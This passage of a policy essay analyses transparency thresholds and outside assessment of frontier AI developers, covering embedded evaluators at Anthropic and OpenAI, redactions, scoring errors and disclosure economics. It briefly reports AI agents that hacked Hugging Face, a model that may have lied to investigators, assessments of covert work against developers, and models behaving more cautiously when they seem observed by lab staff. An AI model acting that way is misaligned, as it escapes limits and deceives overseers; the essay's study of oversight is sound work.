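A transparency threshold based only on publication does not reach AAL-1, however high the pass mark. The minimum in the US purchasing memorandum, for example, requires no outside testing. A developer could also meet all 100 indicators of the Foundation Model Transparency Index without letting anyone test a version of its model with the filters off. More detailed publication would help readers find weak arguments and suspicious gaps, but they would still rely on the developer's account of its tests.

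A transparency threshold could include access for outside assessors, since that is also a form of disclosure. An indicator might be "gives a qualified outsider at least three weeks with the model, with its filters switched off" instead of "publishes the results of its hacking tests". This would correspond roughly to AAL-1. For AAL-2, the indicator could require several months of access, including access to some of the model's internals and to the company's records of all its hacking tests, including unpublished ones.

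Such indicators would be fairly easy to score, because an auditor can confirm how long the outsiders worked and what the company refused to show them. But they would measure only the opportunity to check a claim, so a regulator would need a separate rule for what happens when a claim fails the check.

The public would also need to know what access the auditors had. Casper and colleagues conclude that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing this and the methods used. The statement "independent experts found no evidence that the model can assist with novel cyberattacks" could be based on three weeks of API testing or three years inside the company, and it would deserve much more trust in the second case.

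## Who does the checking, and what may they publish?

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked a group of scholars how the state should govern AI. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published the following June, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) proposed an approach they called "trust but verify". They wanted developers to publish information about their systems under clear standards as a first step, and outsiders to be able to verify safety claims and risk assessments independently. They also recommended protecting whistleblowers and giving outside evaluators a safe harbour, which shields people who test a model in good faith from legal action. Both measures could bring out information that developers had not chosen to disclose.

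Tobacco was one of their cases. For decades, American cigarette companies publicly disputed that smoking causes cancer, while their own research indicated that it does. Most of the internal documents came out only when lawsuits forced the companies to hand them over. If a law had only required the companies to publish their view of the risk, they would probably have published more denials.

The comparison is imperfect because outside scientists could study smokers without the tobacco companies' help, but they can't study an AI model that only its developer's staff can use. The case for giving outsiders access is therefore, if anything, stronger for AI.

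SB 53 followed the advice on disclosure and whistleblowers, but it gives officials few means of checking what companies disclose. Most checking in late 2026 is therefore voluntary, and the companies largely set its terms.

### Access on the companies' terms

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same.

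According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. It therefore shows the material to evaluators, who publish evidence and conclusions. The first evaluator was METR, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees use Anthropic's equipment and workspace. Anthropic has no veto over their reports, as Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require narrow redactions. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Amodei wanted to be able to remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary. Anthropic may not remove a finding simply because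 it is unfavourable.

Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. One of them is the consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic pays. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Accenture already has the largest deployment of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. These ties are in tension with Anthropic's criterion that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic seems aware of the problem, since it said in the same announcement that the money should come from pooled or government sources, which don't exist yet.

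OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests.
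- Goodfire, which studies the internals of models, will help to monitor and debug training.

Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work. It may be useful for safety, but it is a weak example of outside checking.

OpenAI can ask assessors to redact confidential information and delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week, but OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo finds no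 other evidence, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions.

Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the organization can't publish results about such models, which are the ones the public knows least about. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which Transluce can also approach directly if it has a dispute with OpenAI.

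| Arrangement | Who selects the assessor | Who pays | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR took no fee for its autumn assessment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | More limited rights to publish than METR has |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves each member of the team | Transluce takes no fee, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can publish nothing on internal-only models |

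In all three cases, the company under assessment chose its assessor.

OpenAI's pilot falls some way short of Altman's pledge. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors have narrow scopes and no access to the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It plans a fuller assessment in early 2027 but has not finalised the details with OpenAI.

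### METR's verdict on Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic shows what the public can gain from an assessor with good access, and how much a company can still withhold. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them.

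METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a summary of the redactions. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

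This motive is reasonable and probably sincere. It also makes evidence about automated research likely to disappear from public reports when it matters most, because competitors would want to copy a technique that greatly speeds up research.

A companion document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), compares Anthropic's account with private data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

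The wording of Anthropic's report also differed between its public and private versions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

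Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its best estimate but left out the uncertainty. No scale for scoring published documents would have detected the omission, because the uncertainty was stated in a document that outsiders could read only if they had access.

METR has also published criticism before. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in an earlier Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion. It then updated its review to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make, and published both versions of the review with an appendix on the differences.

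### Who supplied the tools to investigate OpenAI's agents?

The investigation of the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face was a harder case, because the assessors were examining an incident that had already embarrassed the company. They had planned to spend two days on it but took six, working mainly from records without access to the model involved. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

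They used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for most of the reading. It used about $400,000 in credits, or roughly $330 for each agent, which OpenAI supplied free. The credits alone were worth about as much as Brundage and colleagues estimated an entire audit would cost at the lowest AI Assurance Level.

METR titled the result a "brief independent investigation" of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. A version of the model that did the reading had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it "lied or deliberately presented a misleading picture". Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the report, called the exercise a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge objected to using "unproven and currently flawed tools" to make up for far too little human time.

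The free credits probably did less damage than the choice of model. Investigators may feel grateful to a company that pays for their inquiry, but they can disclose the payment and try not to let it influence them. They can't easily correct for misleading output from a model unless they read a sample of the messages themselves. A competitor's model would have been less connected to the incident, but using it would have meant sending OpenAI's confidential records to a competitor. An open-weight model run on the investigators' own computers would avoid both problems if it were good enough at the task.

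### What governments require

Several public rules would make outside checking less dependent on invitations, though most of them have yet to take effect.

California's legislature passed SB 813 in late summer 2026. Under this law, California's Government Operations Agency has until the start of 2028 to certify independent verification organisations. The agency will also bring together working groups to develop standards for these organisations, which can test frontier models. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*, published by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, lists SB 813 among the measures enacted in 2026, together with AB 1405, which sets up a register of AI auditors and prohibits anyone who isn't on it from offering an audit.

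These two measures mostly concern who may carry out an audit. Illinois goes further by requiring a yearly audit and setting rules on access, record-keeping and publication. Virginia has only asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would require the largest AI companies to submit their models to independent audits. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, endorsed parts of the bill in September 2026. OpenAI had never before backed a federal mandate for third-party assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The company could still oppose other parts of the bill, and the sections on access and publication would matter most here.

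The EU's scientific panel, established on 1 June 2026, has 60 independent experts, at least 80% of whom must come from countries in the EU or the associated European trade areas. If the panel concludes that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, it can issue a "qualified alert", which activates the European Commission's investigative powers. A third of the members can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer. The experts don't need an invitation from the company, which makes the panel more independent than any of the embedded teams. But they will know far less about a company's daily work than an embedded team does, and they may not know which documents to ask for.

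The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a pledge rather than a law. According to Anthropic, its signatories promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its four agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord, a claim Mowshowitz considers plausible. If OpenAI is right, a company can meet the commitment with assessors who have limited access and limited rights to publish.

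### Capacity, independence and speed

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. No current arrangement is close to that level of staffing. METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn took about 28 person-weeks, a little over half a year's work for one person.

Assessors are getting more money to hire with. METR raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, and Accenture can presumably hire faster than a nonprofit can. But experts in frontier AI are scarce, and developers compete for them. Assessors can have AI do some of the reading, as METR did at OpenAI, but then they have to trust another model. In the short term, narrower assignments are a better way to deal with the shortage. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research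 had a clear target, OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities in it in three weeks.

Independence is harder to secure. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Embedding auditors in AI companies could make this worse. Chiodo describes auditors who go to the Friday drinks and find it difficult to criticise people who have become almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

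METR's published work is the best reply to the concern that companies may capture their assessors. METR disagreed with Anthropic over the early warning threshold and told readers how much evidence the company had removed. A captured assessor would probably have done neither. Still, outsiders cannot see the criticisms an assessor decided not to make, so this record is only partly reassuring.

Gyges also objects that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't take away, and METR's record doesn't resolve this objection. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't ask its supervisor to leave. An assessor that needs the company's goodwill to return next year has a reason to be gentle, however honest its staff are. A legal duty to be audited, as in Illinois, would partly solve this problem, since a company could replace its auditor but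 not go without one. Some of the pressure would remain if the company still chose and paid the auditor, and Anthropic's suggestion of pooled or government funding addresses that remaining pressure.

METR published its view of Anthropic's July models on 5 November, 113 days after the date it applied to. METR estimated that Anthropic was then improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, so a four-month-old finding was behind by roughly eight months of progress at the old pace. Embedding assessors should shorten the delay because they can follow a model through training, but some delay will remain if every report then goes through redaction.

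Methods for assessing risk also lag behind the models. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies rarely make standardised claims that anyone could verify, and there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, so an auditor can offer little more than a judgment. This is a good reason to be suspicious of heavy redactions, since other researchers can't improve a method, or notice that it is failing, if they see only the verdict.

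The result of even a careful test may depend on who runs it. Researchers at Transluce found that frontier models adapt their behaviour to the user's apparent identity, and tended to be more cautious with apparent employees of AI labs. The effects were small on average, but an embedded assessor who works on a company's computers may look like an employee to the model, and so may see slightly more cautious behaviour than the public does.

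### Measuring the terms of access

These arrangements differ in ways that are specific enough to score. A transparency threshold that gives credit for outside assessment could be based partly on how many of the assessor's requests the company granted, what the company redacted, how long it delayed publication, and what the assessor had a right to publish.

**Requests granted.** Transluce will report publicly what access it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. A scorer could turn such a list into a percentage, but the percentage could mislead. Suppose an assessor makes 20 requests and the company grants 17, or 85%. If the three refusals include the logs of internal use and the file on a recent incident, the assessment may be nearly worthless. It would help if the assessor marked the essential requests before the company answered. If five were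 essential and the company granted two of them, the more informative figure would be 40%. (These numbers are invented.)

**Redactions.** In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It counted five redactions and assessed the stated reason for each. Anthropic had attributed four to intellectual property, but METR thought that one of the four contained commercially sensitive information and no intellectual property. METR also judged that none of the five passages would have significantly improved the public's understanding of the risk.

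The share of important evidence that readers can see would be a better measure than the number of redactions. A count would have missed the difference between these five redactions and the ones in November, which covered most of the best evidence. METR's November report already has a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss, so a scorer would only need to count the rows. If an assessor listed 12 such items and could publish 5, the share would be 42%.

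A scorer could measure delay by counting the days from when the company receives a draft to when the draft is published. The scorer should count delays for repairing a security flaw separately, because publishing the flaw at once could help attackers. A fixed limit on these delays, agreed before the work starts, would prevent a company from extending the repairs until people lose interest in the finding.

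**The right to publish.** This works better as a list of yes-or-no items than as a number:

- Can the assessor publish without the company's approval?
- Can it publish findings about internal models?
- Can it use what employees say?
- Can it disclose that the company refused or redacted something, and whether this affected its conclusions?

The last right is the most valuable, because it lets readers discount a report when the others are missing. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights "meta-transparency" and describes them as essential to its agreement with OpenAI. METR had a similar right at Anthropic in the autumn, but in its pilot with four companies earlier in the year, any participant could have left without the public finding out.

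The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard on minimum operating conditions for evaluators, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot. If other assessors did the same, readers could compare their terms without piecing them together from announcements and news reports.

A scorer would have to consider the four measures together, because a company that shows an assessor very little has very little to redact. If scored on redactions alone, Anthropic would look worse than a more secretive company, even though METR could describe what was missing only because Anthropic had let it see the evidence. The record of requests can also make a secretive company look better, because an assessor who expects a refusal may never ask, and the record would then show no refusal to lower the company's score.

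## Where could the pass mark be set, and how would developers respond?

A regulator could set the pass mark as a minimum total score, a list of compulsory items, or a shorter list combined with a minimum total score. The published marks of the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index show which of the 13 companies it assessed would have passed under each rule.

### Three rules applied to 13 companies

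If the pass mark were a total score of 60, three of the companies scored by Wan and colleagues would pass: IBM (95), Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66). The same three would pass at 50, because no company scored between 47 and 65. At 40, Anthropic (46) and Google (41) would also pass, and Amazon would miss by one point.

Suppose the regulator picks four of the index's risk indicators for the compulsory list: the results of risk tests at release, the parties contracted to evaluate risks, the risks each safeguard addresses, and the effect of the safeguards. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI met all four. AI21 Labs met three, and Writer and Google met none.

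| Rule | Companies that pass |
|---|---|
| Score of 60 | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs |
| Score of 50 | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs |
| Score of 40 | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs, Anthropic, Google |
| Four compulsory risk items | IBM, Anthropic, OpenAI |
| The four items and a score of 40 | IBM, Anthropic |
| The four items and a score of 50 | IBM |

IBM's place in the lower half of the table is uncertain because it got its point for the effect of its safeguards by explaining why it had not measured risk without them. If the regulator required a measurement, only Anthropic and OpenAI would pass the compulsory list, and no developer would both pass the list and score 50.

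A total score lets a developer make up for disclosing little on one subject by disclosing more on another, which is how Writer and Google can reach 40 without any of the four risk items. A compulsory list prevents this, but one badly chosen item can make every company fail, as would happen if the regulator added train-test overlap.

Whether it makes sense to combine a core with a score depends on what the regulator wants the score for. OpenAI meets the core but fails at 40 because it disclosed little about subjects like its training data, computing and energy use. Those are legitimate subjects for disclosure, but they are mostly of little help to someone checking a claim about biological weapons. A regulator that cares about copyright or energy as well as severe risks would do better to write a separate list for each than to use one total, where disclosure on one subject can make up for a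 lack of it on another.

### What a pass would mean

None of these rules separates safe developers from dangerous ones. With a pass mark of 50, all five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index would fail, while three companies that sell mainly to other businesses would pass. If developers had to pass before they could sell their models, most of the leading models would be shut out of the market. If failing led to an inspection instead, ten of the 13 companies would be inspected, so the rule would do little to narrow the list.

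A developer can also pass with terrible risk test results, because it gets the point for publishing them whatever they show. This is the right rule, since otherwise the developer would have a reason to hide terrible results. A pass therefore means at most that outsiders have something to examine.

The meaning of a pass mark also changes when the indicators do. Nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions. At a mark of 50, six of them would have passed in 2024 but only three in 2025, with Anthropic, Meta and Mistral falling below the mark. Meta's and Mistral's scores fell so far that they might well have failed under any version of the indicators. Anthropic's score fell only from 51 to 46, in the year the indicators changed. A company in that position could fairly complain that it had been judged by different criteria. A regulator could avoid this complaint by scoring a sample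 of old disclosures under the new criteria and adjusting the mark before it takes effect.

### Scoring errors

Suppose a scorer misjudges each of 100 yes-or-no items 5% of the time, and the errors are independent. Each item adds 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 to the variance of the total score, so all 100 add 4.75. The standard deviation is the square root of 4.75, or about 2.2 points.

An error rate of 5% is plausible. The index's two scorers disagreed on 10.6% of their marks before discussing them. If both made mistakes equally often and independently, each was wrong about 5.6% of the time. The discussions should have removed many of these errors, but not those that both scorers made.

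With a pass mark of 50, errors at this rate matter mostly to developers within a few points of it:

| Score the developer deserves | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 48 | 27% |
| 50 | 59% |
| 52 | 86% |
| 55 | 99% |

How much this matters depends on what the threshold does. If failing triggers further questions, a developer that deserves a score of 52 but fails has to answer them unnecessarily. If passing exempts a developer from duties, the worse mistake is to exempt one that deserves 48. A regulator could guard against that by granting the exemption only at 54 or above, a margin of nearly two standard deviations.

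Errors matter much more with a compulsory list, because a single one can fail a developer. At an error rate of 5% per item, a developer that fully complies with 20 compulsory items would pass all of them only 36% of the time (0.95^20). With four items, it would pass 81% of the time. This is a good reason to keep the compulsory core short, and an even better reason to give developers a right of correction. If the developer could contest mistakes and have nine out of ten corrected, the error rate per item would fall to 0.5%, and it would pass all 20 items about 90% of the time.

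A developer's reply to its provisional marks can change whether it passes. In the index, AI21 Labs rose from 47 to 66 after it saw its provisional marks, so a regulator that set the pass mark at 50 and treated those marks as final would have failed it. Not all such gains came from correcting mistakes, since companies also clarified or added to what they had disclosed, on 18.9 indicators on average.

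Letting developers request corrections introduces its own bias, because they will report only the mistakes that hurt them. If the developer that deserves 48 recovers every point it wrongly lost and keeps every point it got by mistake, its chance of passing rises from 27% to 74%. Publishing the reasons for each mark would help, since competitors and watchdogs could then challenge marks that are too high. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues suggest giving developers a limited time to point out factual errors while the evaluators keep editorial control, and the same arrangement would suit a scorer.

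### Would developers disclose without a rule?

A well-known argument in economics implies that developers would disclose more than they have to. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxes that can each hold up to 100 apples. The seller may keep quiet about the number but can't lie. If the seller says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". Likewise, they should take "at least six" to mean exactly six. Buyers assume the worst that is consistent with what they have heard, so the seller may as well tell them everything.

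Paul Milgrom published a similar result the same year in *Good News and Bad News* (1981). In his model, a salesman can conceal data about a product but can't misreport it. If communication is free and the buyer can detect that something is missing, the buyer becomes extremely sceptical, and the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

Suppose each developer has a quality between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and customers pay according to the quality they expect. If no developer discloses its quality, customers expect 0.5, so every developer above 0.5 gains by disclosing. Those that stay silent then average 0.25, so the ones above 0.25 disclose too, and so on until only the very worst have nothing to gain. By this reasoning, a duty to disclose adds nothing to a law against lying.

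The index is hard to reconcile with Grossman's result. Ten of the 13 companies met fewer than half of the indicators, so silence can't be hurting them very much. Part of the explanation is that the result needs statements that are easy to make and easy to check. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is hard to verify because it isn't clear what "best" means. The claim "our model is safe" is hard to verify for much the same reason.

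Customers also have to care about disclosure, because developers lose sales by staying silent only if buyers are sceptical of those that do. Companies that sell mainly to businesses score higher, which fits this fairly well.

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia added a fixed cost of disclosure to the argument. He found that a higher cost raises the quality level at which a firm starts to disclose (summarised in Richardson, 2001, *Discretionary Disclosure*).

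Suppose quality still ranges from 0 to 1 and disclosure costs 0.1. A developer at some quality t is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent. If it discloses, it gets t − 0.1. If it stays silent, customers treat it as the average of everyone below t, which is t/2. The two are equal when t = 0.2, so developers below 0.2 stay silent. Customers know that the silent developers are bad and value them at 0.1. A developer at 0.15 would still lose by disclosing, because it would get 0.05 after the cost of disclosure, compared with 0.1 for staying silent.

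At a disclosure cost of 0.25, half of all developers stay silent, and at 0.5 nobody discloses. For AI companies, the main drawback of disclosing is probably what competitors and attackers might learn. Google gave several such reasons for withholding information from the index, including the risk that details of its training data would help someone poison the data.

Richarson also reports Verrecchia's later finding that a firm's threshold for disclosing information falls as the information becomes more precise, because withholding it then does the firm more harm. Better tests might therefore lead developers to disclose more voluntarily, as well as providing better evidence.

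### Silence with an innocent explanation

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that firms may also withhold information when disclosure is free, if the audience can't tell whether they have anything to disclose. Suppose each developer has a 75% chance of holding evidence about its quality. A silent developer may have bad results or none, so customers have to average over both possibilities.

Again, let t be the quality at which an informed developer is indifferent. The uninformed 25% have an average quality of 0.5. The informed developers below t make up 0.75t of the total and average t/2. The indifferent developer's quality must equal the average of this silent group:

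t = (0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75t × t/2) / (0.25 + 0.75t)

The solution is t = 1/3. Informed developers below one third stay silent, and customers can't tell them apart from developers that never ran a test. Customers therefore value every silent developer at one third, which is more than the informed ones deserve. Half of all developers are silent, and half of those have no evidence.

This is a strong reason to require developers to list every test they ran, including those whose results they withhold. Once customers know that a result exists, withholding it looks bad again. The same reasoning partly justifies the index's practice of giving a point to a company that says it doesn't have a piece of information. Such an answer reveals little about the model, but it distinguishes the company from those that have looked and kept quiet.

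American stock-market regulation offers some evidence of how companies respond when disclosure becomes mandatory. *Carrot or Stick?* compares listed companies' descriptions of their business risks before and after the Securities and Exchange Commission required them. When disclosure was voluntary, companies more likely to be sued disclosed more risks, updated the wording more and wrote more readably. After the mandate, the gap in quality narrowed because the companies less likely to be sued improved.

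A transparency threshold might similarly make the most difference for developers that currently have little reason to disclose. The comparison is only suggestive, because investors have professional analysts who read these documents, and ordinary business risks are much better understood than those of a frontier model. *The economics of disclosure and financial reporting regulation* adds that most findings in this field concern voluntary disclosure and may not apply to mandatory rules.

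### When a warning helps a competitor

A developer that warns about a dangerous capability also reveals that it has built a capable model. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's April 2026 announcement that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The announcement came with a project to help defenders patch their systems, but it also revealed the model's abilities to competitors. Ding acknowledges that public records can't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release plans.

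Ding's paper models this problem mathematically. In it, a laboratory with verified evidence of a danger decides whether to publish that evidence. Publication lets defenders reduce the risk, but a rival may respond by speeding up its research. A laboratory with an advanced project has more to lose if the rival speeds up, so it withholds its evidence more often. The rival knows this, so it treats a voluntary warning as weaker evidence of the laboratory's progress than a compulsory one.

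The surprising result is about rewards for reporting. In an invented example that satisfies Ding's equations, 60% of the laboratories with evidence of a danger are advanced. Advanced laboratories publish their evidence 17% of the time and the others 25%, so about half of all warnings come from advanced laboratories. The rival speeds up after half of the warnings.

If the benefit of reporting rises by 40%, perhaps because a warning counts towards a lighter set of duties, both groups publish 40% more often, at 23% and 35%. But the rival now speeds up after 70% of warnings, so it speeds up nearly twice as often overall. Advanced laboratories still issue half of the warnings. An official who looked only at the number and content of the warnings would see more reporting of the same kind and conclude that the policy was working.

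This is a theoretical result about one laboratory and one rival, and it depends on the rival being able to catch up. If the lead were too large, news of it would discourage the rival. The model also leaves out benchmark scores and other direct evidence of capability, which real announcements often include. The result identifies a downside that someone scoring documents would miss, but it is not a forecast.

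Two of Ding's other results are useful for designing a threshold. First, if laboratories can also report through a confidential channel, the rival may speed up much less often after each public warning. Second, if a laboratory gains nothing from a warning except a lower risk of an accident that would also hurt it, its voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk even after the rival reacts, because otherwise it wouldn't publish them. An outside reward removes that guarantee. A regulator that gives credit for warnings should therefore probably give as much for a confidential report as for a public one, provided the regulator passes the information on to the defenders who need it.

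### The incentive not to look

A developer that must disclose its test results can avoid revealing bad ones by not testing. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, show that firms may test less under a mandate for this reason.

The numbers from Dye's case can illustrate this. When disclosure is voluntary, customers value a silent developer at one third. If a developer runs a test, the result is below one third a third of the time, and the developer stays silent and is valued at one third. Otherwise it publishes the result and is valued at two thirds on average. Its overall average is 5/9, compared with one third if it hadn't run the test, so the test is worth 2/9, or about 0.22.

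When disclosure is mandatory, silence can only mean that the developer didn't test, and customers value it at the overall average of 0.5. A developer that tests has to publish whatever it finds, which is also 0.5 on average. The test is now worth nothing, and any cost at all would be a reason to skip it. (In Polinsky and Shavell's fuller model, a test keeps some value under a mandate, because the firm can set a better price when it knows the risk. But it is worth less than when the firm may keep quiet.)

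Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. A mandate is clearly better for the information firms already have, but it may leave firms with less information. The choice doesn't matter if firms must pay for all the harm they cause, because customers know they will be compensated. That result offers little reassurance about the severe risks at issue here, because a catastrophe could cost far more than any AI company could pay.

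AI developers do have other reasons to test. They need to know what a model can do in order to sell it, and many of their staff worry about the risks. But the index suggests that the need to sell a model motivates tests of its capabilities much more than tests of its risks.

The government could also require firms to test. Polinsky and Shavell point out that a duty to disclose would not have this drawback if the government could perfectly control how much firms test. In practice, regulators know too little to do this well. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and don't require them to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test whether a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is toxic.

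A rule that named particular tests for AI models would have the same gaps and would go out of date faster. A rule could instead require a test for each severe risk and let an outside assessor choose or approve the method. This has some precedent, since the EU's Code of Practice already expects its signatories to do a full risk assessment.

A scorer can also help by withholding the point from developers that haven't gathered the information. The index did this for train-test overlap, and IBM promised to measure it for its next models. A promise is weak evidence, but a regulator would want developers to respond this way. The regulator would have to decide for each indicator whether "we don't know" is an acceptable answer. It seems acceptable when the question is how many people use an open model, but not when it is whether a frontier model helps people make weapons.

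### Aiming at the pass mark

In the usual statement of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. People who need a certain score look for the easiest way to get it.

Anthropic, with 46 points, could easily reach 50 by naming its computing provider, publishing the terms of its bug bounty, explaining how requests to delete data affect training, and adding an organisation chart. It got no credit for any of these in 2025. All four would be real disclosures, but none would help anyone judge whether Claude is dangerous.

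A pass mark may also discourage developers from disclosing more than it requires. In a theoretical model by Suijs and Wielhouwer (*Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat*, 2019), companies that face a threat of stricter rules mostly disclose just enough to prevent them. In many cases the threat works only if some companies disclose more than others, which tempts each company to leave the disclosure to the rest. Under a transparency threshold, each developer would have to reach the mark itself, so it couldn't rely on its competitors. But IBM would have little reason to keep its score at 95 if 50 were enough to pass.

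With enough effort, a company could meet all the formal requirements and be no safer. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) discusses this as "safetywashing" and calls for disclosure duties aimed at substantive safety outcomes instead of lists of metrics. It also suggests making a developer's model card, use policy and licence agree, which would make selective disclosure harder. That seems right, but a careful company could still write three consistent documents that all leave out the same thing.

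The index's record is more encouraging than Goodhart's law would suggest, since the easiest way to score a point is sometimes to disclose the requested information. In 2024, when companies were first asked for reports, every company with an earlier score published something new. For AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, new information accounted for roughly half of their points. Some companies set up internal procedures for answering. IBM's habit of copying the format of the sample answers looks like teaching to the test, but it also makes the answers easier to compare.

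The danger is greatest where the easiest answer to give differs from the useful one. A regulator can reduce it by basing the compulsory core on the evidence people need, changing some of the other items each year, and checking a random sample of answers against the company's records. Changing items makes scores harder to compare over time, so it would be better to keep the core the same.

### Burying the evidence

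A developer can also comply by publishing too much. A scorer would give the point for a worrying result disclosed on page 190 of a system card, but few people will find it. Wan and colleagues report that companies' answers have become longer over the years, partly because the team asked for answers readers could understand without opening other documents.

AI makes this tactic less effective. The AI agent that searched alongside the index team did best on information scattered over many web pages, such as use policies and monitoring after release. It found additional material on 14 such indicators for Alibaba and 12 for Mistral. It did worse when the information had to be found by reading a few documents closely, as is the case for most facts about training. It also returned passages that looked relevant but weren't, and it often took an expert to identify them. The team ran this experiment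 in 2025, and newer models would probably do better.

More simply, the regulator could require a fixed form with one answer per item, a word limit, and a page reference for the evidence. It could also ask for a one-page list of the results that most worry the developer's own staff. Scorers could not easily tell whether the list was complete, but a developer that left something off would have a hard time explaining the omission after an accident.

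### Small developers

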